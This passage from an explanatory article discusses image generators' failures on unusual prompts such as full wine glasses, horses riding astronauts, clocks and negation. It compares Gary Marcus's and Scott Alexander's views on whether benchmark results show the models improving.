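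A wine glass filled to the brim is a simpler test of the same kind. Photographs usually show wine glasses about a third full, and ChatGPT was once well known for drawing them that way even when users asked for a full one. OpenRouter's *Media benchmarks* still uses the full glass to test whether a model follows the prompt or its training pictures. Visitors can compare the results, but the page gives no pass rates, so it doesn't establish which current models draw a full glass reliably. A success would also be hard to interpret, because the example is so famous that people have trained models on it. Cazzaniga cites a 2025 blog post about fine-tuning Stable Diffusion to draw full wine glasses.

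### Do the failures fade?

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus sees such failures as a sign that image generators match statistical patterns without understanding language. He made this argument in 2022 with the example of the horse and the astronaut. Three years later, in *Image generation*, he tried again with Google's Imagen 4. All four attempts failed to put the horse on the astronaut, and the model also failed to draw a watch showing 3:20. He then asked ChatGPT for a tree on top of a monkey, a phrase he chose because developers couldn't have trained on it, and got a tree growing out of the monkey. Marcus accepts that users can often get the picture they want by rewording the prompt, but he objects that they can't count on the model to interpret any given prompt correctly.

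The blogger Scott Alexander expects the failures to disappear as models improve. In June 2022, he bet a reader $100 that within three years an image generator would get every detail right in at least one of ten pictures for three of five complicated prompts, such as an astronaut in space holding a fox wearing lipstick. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, the best models managed none of the prompts in June 2022, one that September and two in January 2024. In June 2025, ChatGPT's 4o model managed all five at the first attempt. Alexander sees no fundamental difference between pattern matching and understanding. He thinks models move from shallow patterns to deeper ones, and people call it understanding once the patterns are as deep as their own.

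The two men judge models by different standards. A model that gets a prompt right 20% of the time has an 89% chance of producing at least one correct picture in ten attempts (1 − 0.8¹⁰), which would satisfy the terms of the bet. Marcus would call the same model unreliable because it fails four times out of five.

The clock results show that some generators can draw times other than 10:10. GPT 2.5 Sunburst and the faster GPT 2.5 Flare each drew 54 pictures from text alone on the two platforms, and every clock was right. OpenAI has since replaced both, and Meow Apps' *ai image model comparison* (2026) ranked GPT Image 2.6 Sunburst first for quality in December. But Marcus's complaint about reliability still applies to most models. On the main platform, 11 of the 20 current models never got all three clocks right in nine attempts when the prompt gave the times in digits.

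Alexander's prediction holds up well for unusual pairs of objects, which even open models now draw correctly most of the time, but less well for negation. In tests by Elfatairy and colleagues, FLUX.2-dev followed a single positive requirement in 76.3% of pictures, compared with 36.1% for Stable Diffusion 1.5, which is years older. With a single negated requirement, FLUX.2-dev scored 42.6% and Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored 44.1%. The older model probably passes partly by ignoring the forbidden word, so it isn't really better at negation. But open models have evidently improved less at leaving things out than at drawing what a prompt asks for. Of the three commercial models that Gautam and colleagues tested, Midjourney v7 did no better than the open ones. GPT-Image-1.5 and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image, both since replaced by newer versions, did better but still poorly.

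Improvement on one kind of unusual picture does not guarantee improvement on another. Nano Banana Pro came first in the counterfactual benchmark but was among the weakest models at drawing clocks. Alexander found that 4o still failed when he combined the fox, the lipstick, the raven and several other details in one prompt. He thinks models will manage such prompts once they can draw part of a picture, check it against the prompt and continue. BAGEL-CoT's gains suggest that planning helps, although the model still failed most of the counterfactual prompts.

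A commenter on Astral Codex Ten objected that publicly known examples are a poor test of general ability, because developers can train on them. The same objection applies to the clocks, since the press had written about the 10:10 habit long before Cazzaniga's study. The times he chose make it unlikely that a model had memorised the answers, but a developer could have trained it on clocks showing many different times. That training would teach the model to set a clock's hands but would not make it any better at putting a tree on top of a monkey.
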